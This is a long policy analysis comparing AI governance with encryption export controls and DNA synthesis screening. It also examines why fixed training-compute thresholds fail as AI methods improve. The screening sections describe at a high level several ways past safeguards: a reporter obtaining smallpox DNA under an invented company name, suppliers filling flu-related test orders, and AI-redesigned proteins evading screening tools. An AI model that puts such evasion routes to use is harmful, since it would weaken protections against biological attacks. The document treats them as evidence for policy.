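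The same chips can be used for good and bad purposes, so a ban on sales also stops harmless work. To limit this effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the computing, which is harder to check than where a chip is.

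### Which parts of AI resemble encryption?

Published algorithms and model weights are AI's closest match to encryption. Anyone can copy them at almost no cost, foreign developers produce their own, and a government cannot recall them. Users still need chips to run a published model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

A company's unpublished weights are easy to copy but not yet widely available, so a control on them could still have an effect while the company keeps them secure. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models but left published weights alone, much as the encryption rules had come to treat published code. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026.

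Chips and large data centres differ from encryption in the ways that mattered most in the 1990s. Few companies can make the chips, each chip can be in only one place, and a data centre has an owner whom a government can identify and hold responsible. However, a customer abroad can rent the chips over the internet without importing any. The bureau's November rule therefore requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that sell significant amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Existing providers must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving such customers.

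Rules based on the customer's identity fail if the customer can hide it. American officials have said that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company in days, while uncovering one can take years. Another American rule would extend the bans on listed companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. Even so, a data centre operator that discovers a customer's true identity can cut off access, which the publisher of an encryption program could never do.

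## How has gene synthesis screening changed as DNA became cheaper to make?

Gene synthesis means making DNA to order. A laboratory sends a supplier the sequence it wants, written in the letters A, C, G and T (the four bases of DNA), and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Researchers use made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. Someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus, so many suppliers check each order and the customer placing it. A DNA supplier deals with each customer and can turn an order down, unlike the publisher of a free encryption program.

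Concern about misuse grew after 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made a working poliovirus from its published sequence and purchased DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to have a small piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London, after asking scientists how to choose a harmless piece. Some suppliers were already screening orders by then, but many were not.

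### How suppliers check an order

The supplier's software compares each order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity, checks sanctions lists, and looks for signs of possible misuse. If it finds no problems, it makes the DNA.

When the software finds a match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, ask the customer for more information or refuse it. Many matches are innocent, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives and many legitimate laboratories study dangerous microbes to develop treatments. The reviewer therefore considers the customer's institution, past research and stated purpose. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and contact the FBI. Members of the main industry consortium keep screening records for at least eight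 years, so investigators can later find out who bought a particular sequence.

Faster processors made the old limits on computer exports obsolete, but cheaper DNA does not make a list of dangerous sequences obsolete, because a toxin gene is equally dangerous at any price. Cheaper DNA does affect what share of each sale's revenue goes to screening, how many companies a government has to supervise, and whether customers need a supplier at all.

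### Voluntary rules and the new US policy

Suppliers started screening before any government asked them to. In 2006 seven of them formed a consortium, partly because they wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. They already had an example of poor regulation in a 2004 law, in which Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus to include any derivative with more than 85% of its gene sequence, which arguably covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers therefore worried that they could help commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. A federal advisory board recommended repealing the law two years after it passed.

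The first consortium depended on volunteers and became inactive. Five companies founded its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), in November 2009. Under the IGSC's protocol, members must screen every sequence and customer and have an expert review any match with a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Members may supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine research institutions.

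The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own guidance in 2010, the first from any national government, according to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026). The table shows how the rules have developed since then. The term "nucleic acids" in the names of several measures means DNA and the closely related molecule RNA.

| Measure | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
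|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol, 2009 | Members screen all orders and customers | Voluntary; third version issued in 2024 |
| US guidance, 2010 | Suppliers of double-stranded DNA look for dangerous sequences of 200 bases or more | HHS replaced it in 2023 |
| US guidance, 2023 | The minimum falls to 50 bases, and the guidance now also covers RNA, resellers, users and makers of synthesis machines | Voluntary; the 2026 policy will supersede parts of it |
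| White House framework, 2024 | Federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that declare they screen | The 2026 policy replaced it |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and users follow steps similar to those in the US guidance | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All suppliers in the EU must screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Not yet law |
| US Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced January 2026 | All suppliers selling to US customers must screen | Not yet law |
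| US national policy, November 2026 | Federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that use government-tested screening | Takes effect in stages until October 2027 |

The 2024 framework was the first federal rule to make researchers' funding depend on screening. Its first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and to plan how to extend screening to research without federal funding. The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025 with no new policy. Epstein and colleagues found that some researchers no longer knew which guidelines applied to them.

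The White House issued the replacement for the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The biggest change is in how the government checks compliance. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards for screening software, test it, and try to get test orders past suppliers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

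The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that has campaigned for screening, describes the policy's penalties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. NTI mainly criticizes the policy for covering only buyers with federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) cites an estimate that about 25% of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding.

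Congress could close this gap by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, sponsored by senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would cover every supplier selling to American customers, whoever funds them, and direct the Commerce Department to list sequences of concern. It also provides for audits and for tests that imitate dangerous orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In mid-November, NTI was still urging the bill's sponsors to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress.

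The proposed EU Biotech Act would be broader than the current US rule and would have national authorities audit suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. They also report that a New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The British government has made mandatory screening a priority but still relies on guidance.

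### How far the price has fallen

Making the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002, and the materials would cost less than $1,000 today, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Since the genome has about 7,500 bases, the price has fallen from about $40 a base to 13 cents or less. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds much of the work on screening, wrote the guide.

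The comparison may overstate the fall in price if the 2002 figure includes the scientists' labour. The recent price looks about right, though. At 13 cents a base, a gene of 1,000 bases would cost about $130, which is within IFP's range of $70 to $210 for a typical gene-length order.

The price of DNA fell 300-fold over 24 years, halving roughly every three years. Each year, a dollar bought about 1.27 times as much DNA as the year before. AI chips have improved faster, averaging about 1.4x a year, and most estimates show the cost of a given AI capability falling much faster than the price of DNA.

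### Why checking takes a growing share of each sale

The time an expert spends on a doubtful order does not depend on what the supplier charges for the DNA. If a review costs c dollars, and the order is L bases long at a price of p dollars a base, the review uses up this share of the sale:

share = c / (p × L)

Each time p halves, the share doubles, unless the review gets cheaper too.

Gene synthesis companies were already disagreeing about how to screen orders in 2009. A group of mainly German suppliers had drafted a code of conduct under which experts would judge the closest match to each order. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison against a prepared list instead, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Others in the field criticised the proposal, and the two companies withdrew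 it by September. Both then helped found the IGSC, whose protocol requires human review.

When HHS asked for comments on its guidance in 2020, respondents said screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making DNA, because DNA kept getting cheaper while following up matches still required expensive staff.

Automation has since brought down some of these costs. The SecureDNA project, which began at MIT in 2019, offers free software that compares orders with a database of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted. This keeps customers' designs secret and prevents anyone from using the database as a catalogue. Another free tool, the Common Mechanism, comes from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation founded in 2024. IFP says no supplier in 2026 can credibly claim that screening sequences is too expensive.

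Checking customers still costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while a reviewer helped by AI cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. For a new customer's $70 order, human review would cost 20% of the price and AI-assisted review 1.7%. For a $210 order, the shares would be 6.7% and 0.6%. Checking a repeat customer would cost less per order if the supplier did not have to start again each time.

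Suppliers could save more by sharing customer checks. A researcher who buys from three companies has to prove three times that their work is legitimate. Sentinel Bio is supporting a system that would let researchers do this once and show the same credential to every supplier. In 2010 HHS rejected a similar idea, a shared list of approved customers, because suppliers would have had to reveal their customer lists and update them too often.

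### More suppliers to supervise

Twenty years ago, a handful of companies could agree on a protocol that covered a large part of the industry. IFP now counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Up to five times as many companies sell short pieces of DNA. These counts do not measure how quickly the industry grew or how much each company sells, but with so many suppliers, peer pressure among a few large firms can no longer be enough.

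Large companies have more reason to screen because they have a reputation to protect and can spread the cost of software and expert staff over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. A small company that saves money by not screening can also undercut one that does. Screening mainly benefits the public, and investigators would find it hard to trace misused DNA to a supplier that kept no records.

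Free software lowers this barrier for small suppliers. NTI argued in an early proposal that a shared tool would let new companies enter the market without giving up security or developing their own system. Experts still have to evaluate screening results, however, and respondents told HHS in 2020 that there were too few experts to do so.

### Machines in the customer's laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers let laboratories make their own DNA instead of waiting for a delivery. This bypasses the company that would otherwise have checked the order, so the rules have begun to treat the synthesizer's manufacturer as a supplier.

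The 2023 US guidance asked manufacturers of machines that can make sequences of concern to sell them only to legitimate customers, build screening into the machines and keep track of their use. Several commenters on an earlier draft had pointed out that a manufacturer would need to track each machine throughout its life, and that the draft did not explain how.

The 2026 policy goes further by requiring new machines to refuse any job that a government-tested screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. In a separate report on benchtop machines, IFP says modern cryptography makes secure screening possible even without a network connection. IFP also expects the machines to become much more capable and easier to obtain.

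These rules will have little effect on machines that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, raises this problem in reporting by *Science*, which Wang (2026) summarises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The new policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require it. IFP argues that manufacturers should add screening now, while few machines are in use, because modifying thousands later would be far harder. Yet as far as Sentinel Bio can tell, nobody works full-time on making benchtop machines secure.

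### Shorter sequences and likely function

Some people who commented on the draft of the 2010 guidance thought its minimum length of 200 bases was too short, and others thought it was arbitrary. HHS agreed that it was arbitrary. The final version recommended screening every order for double-stranded DNA, however short, but kept 200 bases as the shortest dangerous sequence that screening had to be able to detect.

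HHS left most short, single-stranded DNA out of screening because it was harder to turn into anything dangerous and harder to screen, but promised to watch for changes. By 2020 most respondents wanted the minimum length for screening cut to 40 or 50 bases, and the 2023 guidance chose 50. Shorter sequences make it harder for software to tell a piece of a dangerous gene from a piece of a harmless one, because they contain less information. Experts may therefore have to review more false alarms while falling DNA prices leave less money to pay them. Better software can offset some of this.

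Suppliers also need to know which sequences count as dangerous. The 2010 guidance used existing lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, which spared suppliers from judging this themselves but left out dangerous genes from unregulated organisms. The 2023 guidance covered any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it comes from. The 2024 framework was to start with regulated organisms, but it counted only their genes known to contribute to harm, so federal policy would for the first time exclude a dangerous microbe's harmless genes.

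A list based on what genes do is more useful than a list of names, but harder to write. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has since sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. AI models can help estimate what an unfamiliar sequence might do, and at least one company, Fourth Eon Bio, which is funded by Sentinel Bio, is using them to screen orders by likely function.

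AI has made screening more urgent. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some screening tools, and that updated software caught about 97% of the dangerous orders in a second test. Mehta and Hopkins argue that standards should be based on what a tool can detect instead of requiring a particular list, because AI could quickly make a list out of date.

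### How well does screening work?

Nobody has found a case of someone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. This is weak evidence that screening works, because such attempts may be rare for other reasons. Building a virus takes practical skill as well as DNA, and people who want a pathogen have other ways to get one.

A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers followed the voluntary guidance. Nine years later, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested 38 suppliers with orders related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 were willing to fill them, including 12 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The consortium said its members had screened the orders correctly and called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with well-known MIT laboratories.

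The consortium has a point, since customer checks are partly meant to let trusted laboratories buy sensitive material. The test therefore cannot show how the same companies would have treated a stranger, but it does show how much can depend on the customer check. The IFP guide says that unpublished studies, including one its authors worked on, also found screening across the industry to be inadequate. Outsiders cannot judge those studies, because the researchers withheld them to avoid exposing weaknesses.

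In another study cited by Epstein and colleagues, Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies. The companies said they treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but their methods varied widely. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) attributes uneven screening to gaps in the guidance, which does not require suppliers to screen orders.

IFP worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande to estimate how far screening would reduce the risk. They modeled a hypothetical attacker who may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or order from one that does. A supplier that catches the order may report the attacker to the police, and an attacker the police don't stop can try again.

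In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% hardly helps, because an attacker can still easily find one that doesn't. The benefit rises quickly above 50% or 60%. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If an attacker chose a supplier at random, those figures would give about a 72% chance of catching a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). More than a quarter of such orders would still get through, so the scheme also depends on attackers fearing they will be caught and on the police acting on reports.

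IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison may be too hopeful. There are many car thieves, and the police can see whether thefts fall, but there is almost no record of biological attacks from which to estimate how many people screening deters. The model's results therefore depend heavily on its assumptions.

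### The case for a mandate, and industry's objections

Many suppliers want governments to make screening compulsory. Their main reason is competition, since a company that pays for experts and customer checks loses business to one that doesn't. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter to Congress that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed alongside Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. (FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, helped organise it.)

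The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated, in an analysis cited by IFP, that each £1 spent on mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits, or a net £150 million a year over 20 years. The cost estimate is probably more reliable than the benefit estimate, because nearly all of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics and nobody knows how likely a deliberate one is.

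A national mandate would also affect suppliers abroad. American customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and foreign companies would have to screen to sell to them. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for US research grants. But even if the United States, China and the EU all made screening compulsory, their mandates would cover only about 69% of the suppliers in IFP's count. Reaching 80% would require other countries to mandate screening too, or more suppliers elsewhere to screen voluntarily.

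Industry's objections are mostly about how governments would write the rules. When HHS proposed its broader definition of dangerous sequences in 2022, several respondents called it ambiguous. Suppliers wanted the government to provide a database, but some warned that publishing one could help people who intend harm. Suppliers also asked for help with the cost of investigating false alarms. A supplier facing heavy penalties and a vague definition would have good reason to refuse legitimate orders.

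In 2021 the Maryland Tech Council opposed a state bill to require suppliers to be certified. It argued that the matter needed federal regulation and that state laws could conflict with each other. The bill's sponsors withdrew it. Since then, California has told its state universities to buy from suppliers with safeguards, and legislators there and in New York have introduced broader bills. Conflicting state laws become more likely the longer Congress waits to act.

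Small suppliers could suffer most from a screening mandate. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb the cost more easily and may benefit from rules that keep competitors out. They suggest clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a new company can buy screening instead of building its own. They also advise against requiring companies to use outside screening services before enough of them exist.

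Some biosecurity experts doubt that tighter rules would reduce the danger much. Epstein and colleagues describe the view that screening requirements are largely for show, because institutions already oversee research with dangerous microbes. Gronvall supports screening but told *Science* that it is only one of many tools, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. She notes that laboratories can alter existing DNA without making any from scratch.

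Even supporters of screening are preparing for it to become less effective. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio welcome the US policy but accept that technical progress may one day make screening less reliable than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio has begun a second programme on other businesses that an attacker might need, including contract research companies and automated laboratories.

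The case for mandatory screening is still strong because sequence checks are cheap, customer checks are getting cheaper, and voluntary screening has left gaps for twenty years. A mandate would make misuse harder to carry out and easier to trace, but it is unlikely to stop every attempt.

### Controls placed at a supplier

After the *Science* study, suppliers could improve their screening by updating software, without waiting for a legislature. The new US policy has NIST maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for comparing orders with it, so both can change while the duty to screen stays the same. By contrast, the 2004 smallpox law defines the virus in statute, so only Congress can correct the definition. AI rules that require suppliers to carry out checks but leave the technical details to an agency would be as flexible as the new screening policy.

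Agencies may not update a control even when they can. HHS promised to review its 2010 guidance regularly, but a White House review that began in 2018 soon stalled. HHS tried again in 2020, and the new version came out in 2023. NIST may have similar trouble, because the 2026 policy gives it a lot to do in under a year and makes its work depend on available funding.

A company that rents out AI chips can also turn customers away, but it usually knows less about what they are doing than a DNA supplier, which has to know the sequence to make the DNA. A cloud company can provide a large amount of computing without knowing what the customer is training.

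A supplier's checks also matter less once customers can do without the supplier. A laboratory with its own synthesizer doesn't have to order from a DNA company, just as someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips doesn't have to use the developer's service. Governments can regulate the equipment's makers, but this works best before many people own the equipment. AI regulators may have less time to do this. DNA took 24 years to become 300 times cheaper. If algorithms improve by 3x a year and hardware by 1.4x, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall by the same factor in about four years.

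## Which features of a training-compute threshold lose their force?

In October 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and California and New York later put the same number into law. Algorithmic progress has meanwhile cut the compute needed for any given capability. To keep covering whatever 10^26 FLOP could produce in 2023, the threshold would have had to fall every year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g a year, then after t years:

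equivalent threshold = 10^26 / g^t

The threshold must therefore fall tenfold every 1/log10(g) years. The table applies this to four of the published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Time for the threshold to fall tenfold | Equivalent in December 2026 of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 3.1 years | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
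| 10x | 1 year | 7.9 × 10^22 |
| 60x | 7 months | 3.1 × 10^20 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, developers can now do with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, what took 10^26 when the US order came out. At 10x, the US threshold is now more than a thousand times too high for the capability it originally marked. The figure for 60x is as implausible as the $210 training run that the same rate implies.

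Nobody is known to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2023, so officials could only guess what such a model would be able to do. The first known model above that level was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, a developer could by then have used a quarter of the compute to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 2023 methods, and would not have had to report it.

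### Ordinary models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that nobody is especially worried about, because developers keep making their training runs larger. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. A legislature would have to multiply the threshold by five each year to keep it near the frontier, but divide it by three each year, on the older standard estimate, to keep it at a fixed capability. The ratio between those two thresholds would grow 15-fold a year and exceed 3,000 after three years.

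Cheaper chips explain little of the growth in training compute. In Epoch AI's median forecast, compute for the largest training run grows 4.6x a year, mainly because developers roughly triple their spending on it each year. Better hardware price-performance contributes 1.3x, and longer runs about 1.13x.

Epoch AI's named list of large models, which ends in mid-2025, contains 33 that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. Two forecasts from spring 2025 cover the following years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for training and divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in the past. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest run and the number of "notable" models, such as those that are widely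 used or highly cited.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Count cited by Kumar and Manning |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | Kumar and Manning, forecast |
| Start of 2027 | No forecast | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI, forecast |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning, forecast |
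| 2030 | No forecast | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI, forecast |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, but both rely on Epoch AI's database, so they could share its errors. The number of models the EU's act covers will differ from these totals. The act doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU, such as in China, but it may apply to companies that modify someone else's large model.

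Most of the newcomers will be well behind the leaders. Kumar and Manning expect only about 15 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with little change through 2028. Epoch AI expects that by 2030 an average notable model will be trained with 10^26 FLOP, the amount used at the frontier in 2025.

Regulators need staff to oversee all these models. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 77 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast came under the act, the unit would have about two models per person. The revenue test in California and New York at least exempts small companies from the heaviest duties.

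Growth may be slower than these forecasts. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3. Developers now publish less about their training, so somebody has probably run a larger one. But *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the big companies have also put a lot of compute into experiments to find efficient methods before they commit to a long run. If that continues, fewer models will cross 10^26 FLOP, but those below it will be more capable.

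### Unequal returns to training

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described three other weaknesses of compute thresholds. An operation at one stage of training can add far more capability than an operation at another, the usual counting methods omit some compute, and a model can gain abilities after training ends.

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so total compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Reasoning training changed this. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On the hardest questions in the MATH mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. By one estimate, o1's reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and spending the same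 compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and it is uncertain whether o1 was built on GPT-4o. o1 also spends longer on each answer, so some of the gain comes from inference. The paper's second example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning, a stage that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

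A law that adds up all training compute counts every operation equally. An extra 10% of compute raises the total by the same amount whether the developer uses it for pre-training or for training the model to reason, though the reasoning training may produce a far more capable model. A law that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler advised, would exclude the reasoning training altogether.

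Compute for reasoning training was reportedly growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025. At that pace it would have caught up with pre-training within about half a year, and after that it could only grow as fast as developers' total budgets. A law that counts post-training will therefore cover the larger runs. Total training compute is most misleading when a method is new, because the method then takes little compute and is very effective.

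### Distillation and other uncounted compute

Distillation uses compute to train a large "teacher" model, run the teacher to produce examples, and train a smaller "student" on them. Regulators usually count only the student's training. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to help train two smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates Behemoth's training compute at about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which a count of the students' own compute would leave out.

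It is hard to say how a law should count the compute used to train the teacher model. If the law added all of it to the student's total, every small model distilled from a large one would cross the threshold, however weak it was. If it added only the compute used to produce the examples, the total would leave out most of what made the student capable. This omission matters less when one company trains both models, because the regulator already knows about that company from the teacher. But a company that collects answers from a competitor's model can train a capable student without coming near the threshold.

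Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft trained its phi-4 model partly on text that GPT-4o had written, and producing that text used about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind acknowledge that this share is unusually large. The EU counts compute for synthetic data and the Biden order did not, but developers now use models for much more than writing training text. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, developers had other models create practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also sort and filter training data. It isn't obvious how much of this work should count towards a model's training-compute total.

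Developers also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. To build one, a laboratory may generate millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Current rules reportedly leave out all the compute used to build reward models.

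Governments would have trouble discovering these omissions because they depend on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU's act nor the Biden order provided an independent technical way to check reported compute or to detect developers that used distillation to avoid the threshold. Outsiders' estimates are too rough to make up for this. Epoch AI rates its estimates as highly precise for only nine of the 33 models on its list. Its estimates based on test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose true compute it knew.

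### Tools and longer inference

A developer can make a model more capable without any more training compute by giving it tools and letting it work for longer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code lets Claude use outside tools and databases to write software, and OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them.

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run at inference, by having the model produce many answers and choose among them, or reason for longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that this might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26, though the hundredfold saving is an illustration and may be too optimistic. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training raised performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. Even a 20-fold gain would let a model trained with 5 ×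 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and American thresholds, perform like one trained with 10^26.

Generating a single long answer takes little compute, but running thousands of copies of a model takes a lot of hardware. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous uses of inference need that much compute, they may be possible only in large data centres that governments could already be monitoring.

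The EU's threshold doesn't count the compute used when people run a model, but officials can designate a model that falls below it. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk. Its guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) is still preliminary. Designating a model below the threshold also requires officials to notice it first, and the threshold was supposed to save them that work.

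### Why a lower number is not enough

If better pre-training were the only change, a legislature could correct for it by lowering the threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind accept this, but they doubt that lowering the threshold would be enough to correct for the other changes, because nobody knows how much capability each use of compute adds or how the uses affect one another.

A training-compute threshold can't always separate stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so if o1 added less than 10% to that, its total was below 4.2 × 10^25. A threshold between the two would cover o1 and leave out the weaker GPT-4o, but it would also cover Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an older model that is also weaker than o1 and took an estimated 5.0 × 10^25. Conversely, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to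 Transformer, assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Lowering the threshold also adds many more models. In 2023 there were four notable models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, by Kumar and Manning's count. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models, notable or not, that were probably above 10^23. If methods have improved 10x a year since October 2023, a threshold lowered at the same rate would now be slightly below 10^23. Regulators would have hundreds of models to examine, and could still miss a distilled model or a modest one with good tools.

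This would be a more serious problem for a ban on dangerous training runs. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement under which governments would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and monitor large groups of chips. As training methods improved, governments would have to lower the limit and inspect smaller and smaller groups of chips. He thinks the approach would probably become infeasible eventually, for example if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments that wanted the ban to last more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well.

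### Does a threshold need to measure risk?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, she holds that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds do not account for what developers can gain at inference.

Heim and Koessler replied that some of these problems are real but that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of a threshold. They defend compute only as a first filter, which has to be cheap to apply and available early. Capability tests come too late for that, as do user counts, which are unknown until after release.

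Hooker's argument is very strong against using compute for denial, where a government bans a model or dictates its safeguards based on FLOP alone. A threshold used as a filter can tolerate a loose relationship between compute and risk, if models above the line are still much more likely to need attention than those below it. That remains true for new capabilities, since the leading developers still do most to extend what AI can do and use very large amounts of compute. It is less true for capabilities that have existed for a few years. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship to weaken gradually, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls 10x a year, a threshold would be ten times too high after one year, which is fast by the standards of legislation.

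In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball contrasts compute thresholds with banking law, which can treat large banks more strictly because banks generally want to grow. He argues that every AI developer already wants to cut compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. As an example of how fast companies were cutting compute, Ball cites a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth as many parameters.

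Heim and Koessler give a partial answer. With a given method, a developer who uses less compute to avoid the law gets a weaker model. The largest developers have also used their savings to train better models, which is why their training runs grew about 5x a year even as methods improved. The incentive Ball describes probably matters most to a company whose model would fall just above the threshold.

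Ball also argues that legislators face a dilemma. If they keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, it will eventually cover much of the industry at great cost. Raising the threshold therefore weakens denial, because dangerous capabilities spread below it, while leaving it alone makes the filter too broad. Ball would still accept monitoring through reporting requirements at the frontier.

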